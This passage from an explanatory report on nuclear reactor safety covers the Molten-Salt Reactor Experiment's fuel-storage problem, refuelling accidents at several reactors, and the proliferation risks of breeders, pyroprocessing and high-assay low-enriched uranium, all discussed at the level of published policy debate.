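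Radiation damaged the alloy more than the salt did. Neutrons turned traces of boron in the alloy into helium, which collected between the metal's grains and made it brittle at high temperatures. The designers had expected this and limited the vessel's planned life because of it. After the reactor closed, metallurgists also found shallow cracks in metal that had touched the fuel, and traced them to tellurium, one of the fission products that settle on the walls. Samples of a modified alloy containing titanium resisted the embrittlement well, but a few years in a small reactor are not enough to show that a power plant's walls would last for decades.

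### What the MSRE showed in operation

The MSRE's first attempt at high power, in January 1966, failed within hours. Oil had leaked into the gas system, where heat and radiation turned it into a kind of varnish. A few grams blocked small passages and a filter, and the repair took almost three months. In July a cooling fan broke apart, and salt later froze in the gas lines. Those lines became restricted again several times, including in 1969.

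The reactor itself ran well. Its longest run lasted 188 days, and it was critical (sustaining a chain reaction) for 80 percent of its last 15 months on its first fuel. In 1968 the staff removed 218 kg of uranium from the salt by treating it with fluorine gas for 47 hours, then refuelled with uranium-233, a weapons-usable isotope that reactors make from thorium. Power then began to jump by 5 to 10 percent for a few seconds about ten times an hour, probably because gas was collecting in the core and escaping. The jumps stopped when the operators slowed the pump, and later faded even with the pump at full speed.

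GAIN's *Module 10 Operating Experience*, US training material on MSRs, reports that the reactor ran for the equivalent of 13,172 hours at full power, or about 18 months. That is a good result for a first attempt, but the reactor never drove a turbine or bred its own fuel. It also lacked a connected chemical plant to continuously remove fission products from the salt, which Rosenthal, Haubenreich and Briggs (1972), in *The Development Status of Molten-Salt Breeder Reactors*, describe as a basic feature of its successor's design. The US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a commercial version could require another $2 billion in direct costs, more than $12 billion in 2020 money, and the programme lost its support.

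### The uranium that left the stored fuel

The most serious problem developed after the MSRE closed. In December 1969 the operators drained the fuel salt into two tanks, where about 4,650 kg of it froze with some 37 kg of uranium inside. Radiation slowly broke up the solid salt and released fluorine. The staff knew this, and each year they warmed the salt without melting it so that the fluorine would recombine. Notz's *Extended Storage-in-Place of MSRE Fuel Salt and Flush Salt* (1985) described the fuel as "safely contained".

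The warming drove a different reaction. Fluorine combined with the uranium compound in the salt:

$$\mathrm{UF_4 + F_2 \rightarrow UF_6}$$

Uranium hexafluoride (UF₆) easily turns into a gas. It drifted out of the tanks and through the old gas pipes to a charcoal bed, which trapped the uranium. In 1987 staff measured unusual radiation in a room next to the tanks, and they stopped the annual warming after 1989. When they sampled the pipes in March 1994, they found up to 8 percent UF₆ and 50 percent fluorine, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Ending the MSRE*. They had expected a few parts per million of these gases.

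About 2.6 kg of uranium was in the charcoal, inside a pipe standing in a pit full of water. Sautman (1995), in *Molten Salt Reactor Experiment*, a review for a federal safety board, explains that as little as about 550 grams of uranium-233 can sustain a chain reaction when evenly mixed with water. Calculations showed that the water around the pipe could not start a chain reaction, but water leaking into the charcoal could have. The fluorine had also formed compounds with the charcoal that could react violently if heated. Jim Rushton, who led the clean-up, said there was "a significant potential for disaster".

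The laboratory moved its staff out of the building, drained the pit and isolated the charcoal. Early estimates were that less than 5 kg of uranium had left the salt, but Peretz and colleagues later found that about half of the total had. Solid uranium compounds had blocked some of the pipes, so engineers built bypasses and used a reactive gas to clear the plugs. In 1998 they treated the charcoal with ammonia to make it safe to remove. According to the US Department of Energy (2026), workers removed the uranium in the charcoal in 2001 and most of the uranium-233 in the tanks in 2008. The remaining salt still produces small amounts of uranium hexafluoride. Engineers installed a system to flush the gas out continuously in 2024, and demolition has not yet begun.

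None of this happened in a running reactor, and the sealed pipes prevented a release. The staff could have avoided the problem by removing the uranium in 1969, as they had done the year before. But they had reheated the fuel every year to keep it safe, which made the problem worse. MSR fuel needs chemical treatment, or at least close chemical supervision, long after the chain reaction has stopped.

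### Lyman's case and the designers' answers

Lyman concludes that there is no compelling evidence that MSRs will be safer than LWRs. Besides the gas and the short time for draining, he points out that low pressure makes it easier for floodwater to enter the reactor, where it could cause a steam explosion or react with hot graphite. He also disputes the claim that an MSR's chain reaction always weakens as it heats up, writing that later analysis found this to be wrong for the MSRE. That is hard to reconcile with the operators' tests at 1, 5 and 8 MW, in which the reactor was stable and behaved much as predicted. His doubt is more convincing for larger graphite designs, since calculations have shown positive coefficients for some of them.

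Several developers have answered with changes to their designs:

- Terrestrial Energy dropped the freeze plug and limited the size of its core, so that natural convection could cool the fuel where it is.
- The MSFR's designers added active drain valves and a deliberately weak spot in the floor, which would steer escaping fuel into the tanks if the vessel failed.
- Moltex puts its fuel salt in metal tubes, which hold xenon-137 long enough for it to decay into caesium inside them.

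These responses are reasonable, but each has a drawback. A smaller core produces less power, active valves need a signal or power, and fuel in tubes is harder to adjust during operation and relies on cladding, as solid fuel does. An MSR does remove the risk of the core slowly boiling dry and melting, as happened at Fukushima. But its safety depends on pipes, tanks and a gas plant that must contain fission products every day, and there is little evidence that they can do so at full scale.

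### The reactors in China and Texas

The only liquid-fuelled MSR now operating is a 2 MW test reactor in China's Gobi desert, in Gansu province. 郭 and 许 (2026) report in *从零起步 他在“无人区”拓荒未来核能*, a newspaper profile of the project's leader, that salt froze and blocked a pipe in summer 2023, just before the first fuel loading. The team switched to a backup plan, started the chain reaction in October 2023, reached full power in June 2024 and added thorium in October 2024. 钛媒体's *中国商用钠冷快堆CFR1000完成标准设计* (2026) cites an official Chinese report confirming that the reactor has converted thorium into uranium fuel.

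The Chinese reactor also has a freeze plug, but it produces only 2 MW, so its salt would warm far more slowly than a large plant's. Its builders plan a 10 MW reactor next and a demonstration plant of about 100 MW by around 2035. *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (蕃新聞, 2026) notes that the builders report much less corrosion with an improved nickel alloy but have yet to show that the alloy can last for decades.

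In Texas, Natura Resources is developing a 1 MW reactor at Abilene Christian University. The NRC granted the university a construction permit in 2024, and the project later joined the Department of Energy's fast-track programme for test reactors. In July 2026 the department approved the project's safety design agreement. World Nuclear News' *Molten salt reactor gets US safety design approval* (2026) describes the approval as the first step in the department's process. The agreement sets the design requirements and how Natura will analyse safety, but the preliminary and final safety analyses come later. Natura has run a loop of flowing salt for 1,000 hours. The department's *Department of Energy Provides Rare Salt Material to Natura Resources* (2026) reports that the company received more than 2 tonnes of reactor salt in September.

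## How often has fuel handling gone wrong?

An MSR's fuel flows through pipes, but the other reactor types need machines to move solid fuel in and out of the core. Those machines have failed in every one of these types. At SFRs, such faults have kept reactors shut for years without harming anyone outside the plant. At the THTR-300, Germany's second pebble-bed reactor, such a fault caused a small radioactive release. At Paks, an LWR plant in Hungary, 30 fuel assemblies overheated and broke in 2003.

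### Three ways to refuel

LWR operators shut the reactor down every year or two, take the lid off the vessel and flood the space above it. A crane lifts out the fuel assemblies one at a time and carries them under water to a storage pool. The water blocks radiation and removes decay heat, which the formula used earlier gives as 6.6 MW for a 3,000 MW core ten days after shutdown. The water is also clear, so the crew can see what the crane is doing.

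SFR operators can't open the vessel to the air, because the sodium would burn. They keep the sodium liquid at about 180°C under inert gas and work through the closed lid. Large plugs in the lid rotate to bring the handling machine over each fuel position. Sodium is opaque, so the crew work "blind", as Sauvage puts it, and use ultrasound to check that nothing is in the way. Used assemblies come out with sodium on them, which staff must remove by remote control in a shielded cell before the fuel can go into water. Sauvage considers the experience at Phénix good, although refuelling took longer as the equipment aged and the rules for tracking assemblies grew stricter.

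GRS notes that a pebble-bed reactor can exchange its fuel while it runs. Pebbles move slowly down through the core and drop out at the bottom. Machinery then sends each one back to the top or, if it has produced enough energy, to storage. The plant doesn't have to shut down to refuel, but its fuel machinery has to work in dry helium and radioactive dust throughout the reactor's life. HTGRs with fixed fuel blocks avoid this because operators shut them down to refuel.

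### Broken pebbles at the THTR-300

The THTR-300, at Hamm-Uentrop in North Rhine-Westphalia, could supply 300 MW of electricity. It first sustained a chain reaction in 1983 and ran for only about 16,000 hours before its owners gave it up in 1989. The AVR's control rods moved inside graphite columns, but the THTR's rods pushed straight into the bed of pebbles.

The rods broke many pebbles. According to Craig (2001), in *Summary of the NRC Delegation Visit to Germany*, German engineers told visiting American regulators that some of the broken pebbles had jammed at the core outlet or in the fuel machinery. Operators reduced the breakage by adding a little ammonia to the helium as a lubricant. Ramana (2016), in *The checkered operational history of high-temperature gas-cooled reactors*, adds that a broken pebble probably blocked a feed pipe in 1985 and helped delay the start of commercial operation.

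The breakage did not measurably raise the radioactivity of the helium. A pebble can crack without breaking the tiny coated particles inside it, so this is good evidence for the strength of the fuel. By the end, 0.6 percent of the pebbles leaving the core were damaged, according to *The Situation of the THTR in October 1989* by Baumer, a director of one of the utilities that owned the plant.

Pebbles in the hot centre of the core also sank much faster than anyone had predicted, because engineers had tested their flow at an even temperature and graphite slides more easily when it is hot. Pebbles at the edge lagged behind and used up more of their fuel. The helium left the core at uneven temperatures, which strained the hot gas ducts. Inspectors later found that 33 of about 2,600 bolts in the ducts had lost their heads, which Baumer blamed partly on neutron damage to the metal.

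Nearly three times as much helium as planned bypassed the core. Among other effects, this put too much pressure in the system that blew pebbles back to the top, so operators had to cut the reactor's power to 40 percent whenever they refuelled. That defeated much of the purpose of refuelling a running reactor. Ramana reports that in about two years of commercial operation, the THTR produced 41.3 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power.

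Baumer argued that engineers had since fixed the fuel machinery and that the plant could have been available more than 70 or 80 percent of the time, but nobody could test his forecast. He said the plant closed because its owners could not cover future losses and the cost of decommissioning. Emptying the core also needed care, because fresher fuel from its upper edge could have rolled towards the centre and restarted the chain reaction. Staff added neutron-absorbing pebbles to prevent a restart.

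The AVR's fuel machinery had also needed frequent maintenance at first, but it worked well after a series of improvements. A few of the reactor's pebbles slipped through widened gaps into the space below the core, where they must stay until workers dismantle the reactor.

### The release of 4 May 1986

Eight days after the explosion at Chernobyl, a fault in the THTR's pebble-feeding system sent radioactive dust into the air. The usual account is that operators were trying to free a jammed pebble. The state's economics ministry reported more generally to the state parliament that staff had operated the feeding system wrongly, which made one of its drives malfunction (Wirtschaftsministerium Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2016). In a short time, the plant used up most of its legal half-year limit for releases of dust-borne radioactivity.

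According to the ministry's report, the operating company had no legal duty to report the release but told the regulator on 8 May. The regulator put the release in the lowest reporting category. On 5 June the Green party complained in a Bundestag motion, *Atomwaffensperrvertrag und nukleare Bestrebungen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (1986), that the incident had stayed secret for four weeks. Both accounts can be true if the regulator knew about the release but the public did not.

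In 2016 a former employee of Brown Boveri, the company that designed the reactor, said the release had been deliberate. He said that filters for the dust had not arrived and that the manager in charge hoped the cloud from Chernobyl would hide the release. He told the regulator that he had no proof. The Pirate Party took up his claim and also said that about three quarters of the fallout near the plant came from the THTR. It cited protactinium-233, which forms in thorium fuel and had reportedly been detected nearby.

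Measurements from 1986 contradict the claim about the fallout. The federal government reported in the Bundestag's *Erhöhte Strahlenbelastung in der Umgebung des THTR am 21. Mai 1986* (1986) that grass and soil samples taken near the plant until early June contained only the mixture of radionuclides typical of Chernobyl fallout. The ministry added that the THTR regularly released some protactinium-233, as its licence allowed, so a trace of it would not prove a large accident. A release did occur, but it was small, and keeping it secret probably did the reactor more harm than the dust did.

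### Bent metal under sodium

In May 1987 operators at India's Fast Breeder Test Reactor (FBTR) rotated a plug in the reactor's lid while a fuel assembly was still partly in the core. This bent the assembly and its guide tube, and damaged the tops of neighbouring assemblies. An interlock should have stopped the plug, but staff had bypassed it. The damage exposed no one outside the plant to radiation, but the reactor stayed shut for about two years.

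Much the same thing happened in June 2007 at Joyo, a Japanese test reactor. A test rig had not fully separated from the mechanism that held it when the plug turned. The rig bent, damaged the structure above the core, and was left sticking up in the vessel, where it obstructed fuel handling. JAEA did not finish replacing the damaged structure until 2014. By then Japan had tightened its rules after Fukushima, so Joyo also needed a new safety approval. Sauvage lists both accidents under the same heading, rotation of the plug.

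In August 2010, workers at Monju were lifting out the machine that had just refuelled the reactor when it slipped from its gripper and fell 2 metres into the reactor vessel. JAEA traced the fall to loose screws, which had let a rod inside the gripper rotate, so the gripper's fingers did not open fully to hold the load. Designers and manufacturers had taken too little care to stop the rod from turning.

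The fall bent the machine's inner tube, which then caught on the sleeve around it and could not come out the normal way. To see the damage, engineers had to build a camera that could work in hot gas and sodium vapour, and test it on a full-scale model. They eventually pulled out the machine and sleeve together and installed a new machine. By October 2009, JAEA had compiled a booklet of 138 possible or past accidents, with only one listed under refuelling.

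Other problems besides the fall contributed to Monju's closure. In December 2010 a cylinder liner cracked in one of its emergency diesel generators, and after Fukushima JAEA gave priority to emergency measures. Regulators then found that JAEA had missed inspections of many components. In 2015, after repeated violations, they recommended that the government find another operator or reconsider the whole project.

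### Ruined fuel at Saint-Laurent and Paks

None of the three accidents under sodium melted any fuel, but on 17 October 1969 about 50 kg of uranium melted at Saint-Laurent A1, a French gas-cooled reactor of an older type. A loading error had left one channel with too little gas to cool it. The reactor used carbon dioxide as coolant and uranium metal as fuel. Nobody presented it as passively safe, but like a pebble bed, it was refueled while running. Nearly all the radioactivity stayed inside the plant, which was out of service for about a year.

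At Paks, a plant with four pressurized water reactors, deposits had built up on the fuel of Unit 2. A contractor cleaned the assemblies in a tank deep under water in a pit beside the reactor. On 10 April 2003 the contractor finished cleaning a batch of 30, but the fuel stayed in the closed tank while a small pump supplied cooling water. Much of this water flowed past the fuel without cooling it. The rest boiled, and the upper parts of the rods stood in steam for hours and became brittle. When the crew released the lid, cold water rushed in and shattered the brittle parts.

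Radioactive gas rose into the reactor hall, and the workers left. Some of the gas escaped through the stack. People living nearby received only a tiny dose, but the unit lost more than a year of operation. Regulators rated the accident level 3 on the seven-level international scale. JAEA rates Monju's 1995 sodium fire level 1.

| Case | Reactor | Damage | Radioactivity outside | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
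| Saint-Laurent A1, 1969 | Older gas-cooled type | About 50 kg of uranium melted | Little | About a year |
| THTR-300, 1986 | Pebble-bed HTGR | None to the core | Dust, within the legal limit | At most 17 days |
| FBTR, 1987 | SFR | Bent assembly and guide tube | None significant | About two years |
| Paks 2, 2003 | LWR | 30 assemblies broken | Gas, with tiny doses | More than a year |
| Joyo, 2007 | SFR | Bent test rig, damaged structure above the core | None significant | About seven years for repairs |
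| Monju, 2010 | SFR | Bent transfer machine | None significant | Never returned to operation, partly for other reasons |

None of these accidents gave the public a harmful dose. Saint-Laurent and Paks came closest to threatening the public because they destroyed fuel and released its fission products. The three SFR accidents threatened only the plants' availability. The THTR accident falls in between because its release reached the surroundings but came from dust already in the circuit.

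### Why passive cooling helps so little

Passive cooling removes heat from a core whose parts are in the right place, but it does not stop a plug from turning too early or a gripper from letting go. A local blockage was enough to melt fuel at both Saint-Laurent and Fermi 1. Once fuel has left the core, it depends on the cooling of its container. The container at Paks was a tank with a badly designed flow path, and the one at Superphénix was a storage drum that cracked.

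Some of the features that make passive cooling possible also make refuelling harder. Sodium carries heat very well, but nobody can see through it. A loose bed of pebbles lets heat out without pumps, but engineers can't easily measure or predict what happens inside it. Designers learned from this and gave later pebble-bed reactors tall, narrow cores, so the control rods can stay in the surrounding graphite and never touch the pebbles.

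Passive features are more useful when a control rod sticks. Deposits from sodium vapour jammed rod mechanisms several times at Phénix, at PFR and at KNK-II, a German SFR. Ramana reports that six pairs of rods at Fort St. Vrain failed to go in fully after a scram signal in June 1984. Tests at EBR-II and the HTTR showed that a core whose power falls as it heats up gives operators time to deal with such a fault.

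### Are there comparable rates?

No good comparison of refuelling faults by reactor type seems to exist. Sauvage says that incidents at SFRs are no different in kind or number from those at other reactors, but gives no figures. JAEA does give figures for accidents and failures reported to the regulator. From 1992 to 2015, Monju averaged 0.4 a year, while Japan's commercial reactors each averaged between 0.1 and 0.8. But Monju hardly ran in those years, so counting per calendar year makes its record look better than it was. The count also includes injuries to workers, and its only fuel-handling case is the dropped machine.

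The figures for HTGRs are no better. *Umweltbezogene Gesundheitsbelastungen*, a report by the neighbouring district of Soest, counts about 49 incidents at the THTR between 1985 and 1989, but it includes faults of every kind, not just fuel handling. When Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the history of HTGRs, it counted only seven that had ever operated, and only three of those used pebble fuel.

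The operating periods that Cochran and colleagues list for 17 SFRs add up to about 370 years by 2010. FBTR, Joyo and Monju each had a handling accident that took years to repair or contributed to a lasting shutdown, a rate of roughly one per 120 reactor-years. At that rate, the world's 367 LWRs would have about three such accidents a year, and they plainly do not. Mistakes therefore seem much harder to recover from when refuelling under sodium, although this estimate rests on only three cases. Two of the three reactors were also small test reactors, where staff handle unusual equipment and a repair can wait longer than at a plant that sells electricity.

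## Did the alternatives make nuclear weapons easier to obtain?

A reactor can protect the public well against accidents and still make nuclear weapons easier to obtain. Accident safety depends on keeping fission products inside the plant, whereas weapons risk depends on who can get concentrated fissile material, chiefly plutonium, uranium-235 or uranium-233. Passive cooling does not stop a government from extracting plutonium from used fuel or a thief from stealing fresh fuel.

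Some safety features lead designers to use riskier fuel. The small, narrow core of an HTGR loses heat easily, but it also loses neutrons, and the uranium-238 in TRISO's tiny kernels absorbs more of those that remain. Cosgrove and Read (2024) explain in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* that designers compensate with higher enrichment. Cosgrove and Read expect larger HTGRs, but not smaller ones, to run on fuel with less than 10 percent uranium-235. Fast reactors of any size need concentrated fuel because fast neutrons split fissile nuclei less readily. If they run on uranium, it must contain more than 12 percent uranium-235.

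The US National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023), a chapter of a review of advanced reactors, distinguishes proliferation, in which a state diverts civil nuclear material to build weapons, from nuclear terrorism, in which a group steals the material. IAEA inspectors try to detect diversion through a system called safeguards, while each country guards its own material against theft.

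### Four fuel cycles

Most LWR operators use their uranium once and then store it. The fresh fuel contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, so nobody can make a practical weapon from it without an enrichment plant. Used fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, or 4 to 5 kg in a typical assembly, but its fission products make it extremely dangerous to handle. This protection fades as the fission products decay. After the first years, most of the penetrating radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, so only about a tenth of it is left after a century.

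A breeder reactor makes more fissile material than it consumes. Neutrons that leave the core enter a surrounding blanket of uranium-238 and turn some of it into plutonium:

$$\mathrm{{}^{238}U + n \rightarrow {}^{239}U \rightarrow {}^{239}Np \rightarrow {}^{239}Pu}$$

To use this plutonium as fuel, operators must reprocess the blanket and the used core, which strips away the radioactive barrier.

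Reactors that burn HALEU can do without reprocessing. The concern is the fresh fuel, and the plants that enrich it.

Thorium reactors convert thorium into uranium-233, which Lyman describes as highly attractive for weapons. Supporters of thorium reply that the uranium-233 usually contains traces of uranium-232, whose decay products emit strong gamma rays that make the material harder to handle. In an MSR, the equipment that treats the fuel can also remove fissile material from it, as the MSRE's staff did when they changed the reactor's fuel.

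The National Academies set out the IAEA's security categories, which run from III up to I, the strictest:

| Fuel cycle | Fresh fuel | Reprocessing needed | Highest category before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LWR, fuel used once | Uranium below 5 percent | No | III |
| HALEU reactor, fuel used once | Uranium at 5 to 20 percent | No | III below 10 percent, II from 10 percent |
| Plutonium breeder | Plutonium mixed with uranium | Yes | I, from 2 kg of plutonium |
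| Thorium | Uranium-233 mixed with thorium | Yes, or treatment of the salt on site | I, from 2 kg of uranium-233 |

### Breeders as a reason to separate plutonium

In the 1950s and 1960s, governments expected nuclear power to grow so fast that cheap uranium would run out. Breeders could in principle extract about a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium as light-water reactors could. The first breeders needed plutonium to start up, so countries that planned to build them also built reprocessing plants, as Cochran and colleagues recount.

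India showed the danger in 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device made with the first plutonium it had separated for its breeder programme. Its first breeder did not start until 1985, but the plan to build breeders had already justified the reprocessing plant that supplied the plutonium.

Breeders have also made weapons material directly. France used the blanket of its Phénix reactor to produce weapons-grade plutonium. Cochran and colleagues cite a calculation that India's larger Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor could produce 90 to 140 kg of such plutonium a year, enough for 20 to 30 weapons. India kept its breeders out of international safeguards when it negotiated a nuclear trade deal with the United States.

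The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require China, a recognized nuclear weapon state, to open its breeder reactors to inspectors. Zhang (2026), in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*, concludes from Chinese sources that the second of two such reactors in Fujian probably began trial operation in autumn 2026, though China had not announced it. Thermal images from October are consistent with that conclusion, but the two reactors share a cooling-water outlet, so the warm water alone does not show which one is running.

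The United States turned against reprocessing after India's test. President Ford held back commercial reprocessing in 1976, President Carter deferred it indefinitely in 1977, and Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership*, which criticizes a later plan to revive reprocessing, describes the policy as a response to the dangers of commercial plutonium. France, Britain, Japan, India and the Soviet Union continued reprocessing.

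By then the economic argument for breeders was also weakening, because uranium had proved plentiful. In 2007 the world's reactors needed about 67,000 tonnes, while known resources minable for less than $130 a kilogram were about 5.5 million tonnes, enough for more than 80 years without further discoveries. Even at that price, uranium made up only about 5 percent of the cost of electricity from a new LWR. Most of the breeders meant to use the plutonium were never built, and by 2010 civilian programmes had accumulated about 250 tonnes of separated plutonium. France and some other countries put part of theirs into LWR fuel, so choosing LWRs does not by itself prevent reprocessing.

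### Did the Integral Fast Reactor solve the problem?

Argonne National Laboratory thought it could recycle fuel without separating pure plutonium. From 1984, its Integral Fast Reactor project paired a metal-fuelled SFR, developed using EBR-II, with a recycling plant on the same site. The usual reprocessing method, PUREX, uses acid and solvents to extract pure plutonium. Argonne's method, pyroprocessing, passes an electric current through used metal fuel in molten salt. The plutonium comes out mixed with uranium, americium, neptunium, curium and some fission products.

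Supporters argue that this mixture is too impure and too radioactive to appeal to anyone who wants a weapon, and that it never has to leave the site. The Science Council's *Safeguarding the nuclear fuel cycle* explains that the process removes the fission products and recycles everything else, whereas PUREX separates out the plutonium. Congress ended the project in 1994 because of fears about proliferation that the Science Council considers exaggerated.

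*Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing* (Bari, Cheng et al., 2009) tested the claim by comparing pyroprocessing and two other methods with PUREX. The team came mainly from six US national laboratories, including Argonne itself. They imagined a plant in a country without nuclear weapons and under full IAEA inspection, and traced how the government might secretly divert material, misuse the plant or openly break its treaty commitments, and how outsiders might steal the product. For each path, they judged how difficult it would be, how long it would take, how likely it was to be detected and the quality of the material.

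Pyroprocessing ranked in the best group, but by a small margin. A government able to run such a plant could easily go on to produce pure plutonium. If it had prepared in advance, it could convert the plant within a few days to a few weeks of breaking its commitments, and the team thought diplomats could need at least that long to agree on a response. The plutonium mixture from pyroprocessing gave more protection against thieves than against governments, because thieves would have fewer resources and nowhere to process it. Even so, its radiation would probably not deter a thief willing to accept injury.

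Cochran and colleagues report that plutonium kept mixed with all the other heavy elements has a dose rate less than a hundredth of what the IAEA considers self-protecting, and thousands of times lower than that of plutonium in used fuel.

The comparison with PUREX also favors pyroprocessing, because most LWR operators do not reprocess fuel at all. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that fuel cycles with reprocessing carry greater proliferation and terrorism risks than using uranium fuel once and burying it. Pyroprocessing makes recycling somewhat safer against theft, but the weapons risk is still higher than for an LWR whose fuel is not reprocessed. Natrium is meant to start without recycling, though several developers told the National Academies that their reactors could recycle fuel in the longer term.

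### The dispute over HALEU

When spent fuel is not reprocessed, the argument is about whether fresh fuel could be used in weapons. In *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), including Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb, challenged the rule that uranium enriched to below 20 percent is unsuitable for weapons.

They trace the 20 percent rule to a compromise by the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954, after studies at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10 percent could not be used in weapons in any quantity, but that a large enough amount enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could. It allowed small quantities enriched to up to 20 percent to be exported for research reactors. Later American security rules kept the 20 percent line but dropped the limit on quantity. The missing limit mattered little while HALEU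 was rare, but the US government now funds more than ten reactor designs whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of it.

Kemp and colleagues estimated from published data that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could be used in a practical weapon. They estimated that an explosion like Hiroshima's, or larger, would take several hundred kilograms to about a tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, an amount a single power reactor could hold. They asked Congress to order a new study by weapons experts, with independent review. They also proposed either limiting power reactor fuel to 10 or 12 percent enrichment or guarding larger quantities of more enriched uranium as Category I material, where the aim is to prevent theft, rather than Category II, where guards only have to detect it early.

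The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, objected in an open letter to *Science*, pointing out that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It opposed a limit set by the United States alone and complained that the outcome of the proposed study seemed to have been decided already. It also called a warning that countries with HALEU could be "only days away from a bomb" inflammatory and unsupported. This last criticism is fair, because the phrase could apply only to a country that had already built every part of a bomb except the uranium core, and the article does not show that any country would have done so.

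Cosgrove and Read doubted the estimate of explosive power and thought that Kemp and colleagues had played down the practical difficulties. Outsiders can more easily judge their argument about costs. Kemp and colleagues had written that a 10 to 12 percent limit would have "only modest economic consequences" for many designs, citing the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors. Cosgrove and Read found nothing in those proceedings that applied to fast reactors. They argued that a limit would make fast reactors impossible or send their designers back to plutonium, which could increase the weapons risk.

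Maize reports in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel replied that the IAEA's standards date from a time when research reactors held only small amounts of HALEU. The society's record of sixty years without diversion from such reactors is therefore weak evidence about plants that hold tonnes of it. According to Maize, Natrium's fuel will be enriched to an average of 18.5 percent and that of Oklo's Aurora, another planned SFR, to 19.75 percent, so a 12 percent limit would rule out both as designed.

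Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, later suggested guarding HALEU as strictly as plutonium once it contains about 20 kg of uranium-235, or roughly 100 kg of 19.75 percent fuel. Currently, no quantity of HALEU falls under Category I, the strictest security category. Stricter guarding is easier to justify than a limit on enrichment because it would not require changes to reactor designs. It would help prevent theft, but it would not stop a government from using its own fuel for weapons, since the government would control the guards.

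Both sides accepted that the risk needed study. The National Academies had recommended an assessment in 2023, and *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025) announced plans in January 2025 to commission one from them. At the time, Hruby led the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal and works against proliferation. She wrote that the risk depends on the reactor type and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) attributes her plan to the *Science* article. She left office within weeks, and Maize called her successor's priorities an open question.

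The US government has meanwhile put more effort into supplying HALEU. *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter from the NNSA's nonproliferation office, describes how the office dilutes surplus weapons-grade uranium to make HALEU for companies and helps them design security into their reactors. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports a third round of conditional allocations in July. The National Academies had also urged the NRC to write security and accounting rules for HALEU. In June 2026 the NRC proposed new rules on the production, use and security of nuclear materials. Edwards (2026), in *Proposed NRC Rule Seeks to Accelerate Nuclear Energy Tech Deployment*, presents the proposal as a way to deploy new technology faster.

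Plutonium is returning as well. The South Carolina Environmental Law Project's *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) objects to a plan to give private companies 19.7 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, and demands a public environmental review first. That is more than 3,000 times the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, which contained about 6 kg.

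### Counting pebbles and flowing salt

Safeguards begin with counting the fuel. In an LWR, the fuel consists of large assemblies that stay in place between refuellings. Inspectors can identify each assembly and see if one is missing. They can also seal the reactor lid and leave cameras running.

A pebble-bed reactor moves its fuel continuously, and the pebbles look alike. The AVR's operators could not say where any particular pebble was, and some slipped out of reach below the core. But each pebble holds only a few grams of uranium, so anyone who wanted 100 kg of uranium would have to get more than 10,000 pebbles past the plant's counters and the inspectors.

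In an MSR there is nothing to count. Inspectors have to measure the fuel in bulk and work out how much is unaccounted for:

$$\text{Unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{arrivals}) - (\text{departures} + \text{closing stock})$$

Measurement errors limit what material accounting can detect. If a plant holds 1,000 kg of fissile material and measures it to within 1 percent, the result could be off by 10 kg with nothing stolen. That is five times the 2 kg at which plutonium or uranium-233 becomes Category I. The reactor also consumes and creates fissile material while it runs, so inspectors must rely partly on calculations. Some material sticks to pipes or leaves with the gas. Uranium accidentally drifted out of the MSRE's stored salt and the loss was overlooked for years, so a theft of that size could be overlooked too.

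The National Academies found that fuel in pebble beds and MSRs is harder to account for, and to monitor with cameras and seals, than stationary solid fuel. They added that safeguards designed for uranium and plutonium do not fit thorium fuel cycles. They recommended that the United States open new reactor types to the IAEA so that inspectors could develop methods before other countries buy the reactors. Small reactors also need more guards and inspections, because they spread the same electricity generation over more sites.

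### The weapons route through LWR fuel

Lyman, whose overall ratings of the designs count weapons risk alongside accident safety, notes that the plants that enrich LWR fuel can also produce weapons-grade uranium. Enriching uranium for an LWR already does much of the work, because it removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. One kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kg of natural uranium, 20 kg of 5 percent fuel, 5 kg of 20 percent fuel or 1.1 kg of 90 percent uranium. HALEU is closer to weapons grade than LWR fuel is, but a country with its own enrichment plant doesn't need HALEU reactors to make weapons-grade uranium.

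Used TRISO fuel is a poor source of plutonium. The coatings that hold in fission products also make the fuel hard to reach. An adversary would have to break open enormous numbers of tiny, hard particles and then separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive material. The used fuel from an HTGR that uses its fuel once may therefore be less attractive for weapons than used LWR fuel, although the HTGR's fresh fuel is usually more attractive than the LWR's. The National Academies caution that such chemical and physical obstacles only delay an adversary.

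Weapons risk therefore depends less on the type of reactor than on the rules around it. An LWR poses little weapons risk in a country that buys its fuel abroad and admits inspectors, but having one can give another country a reason to build an enrichment plant. Bari and colleagues advised limiting reprocessing to a few countries with strong nonproliferation records, whichever method they use. Protection against theft is less regulated. A treaty requires its members to guard nuclear material, but unlike the safeguards system, it doesn't give international inspectors the power to check that they do.

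## Do accident counts and risk estimates show that any type is safer?

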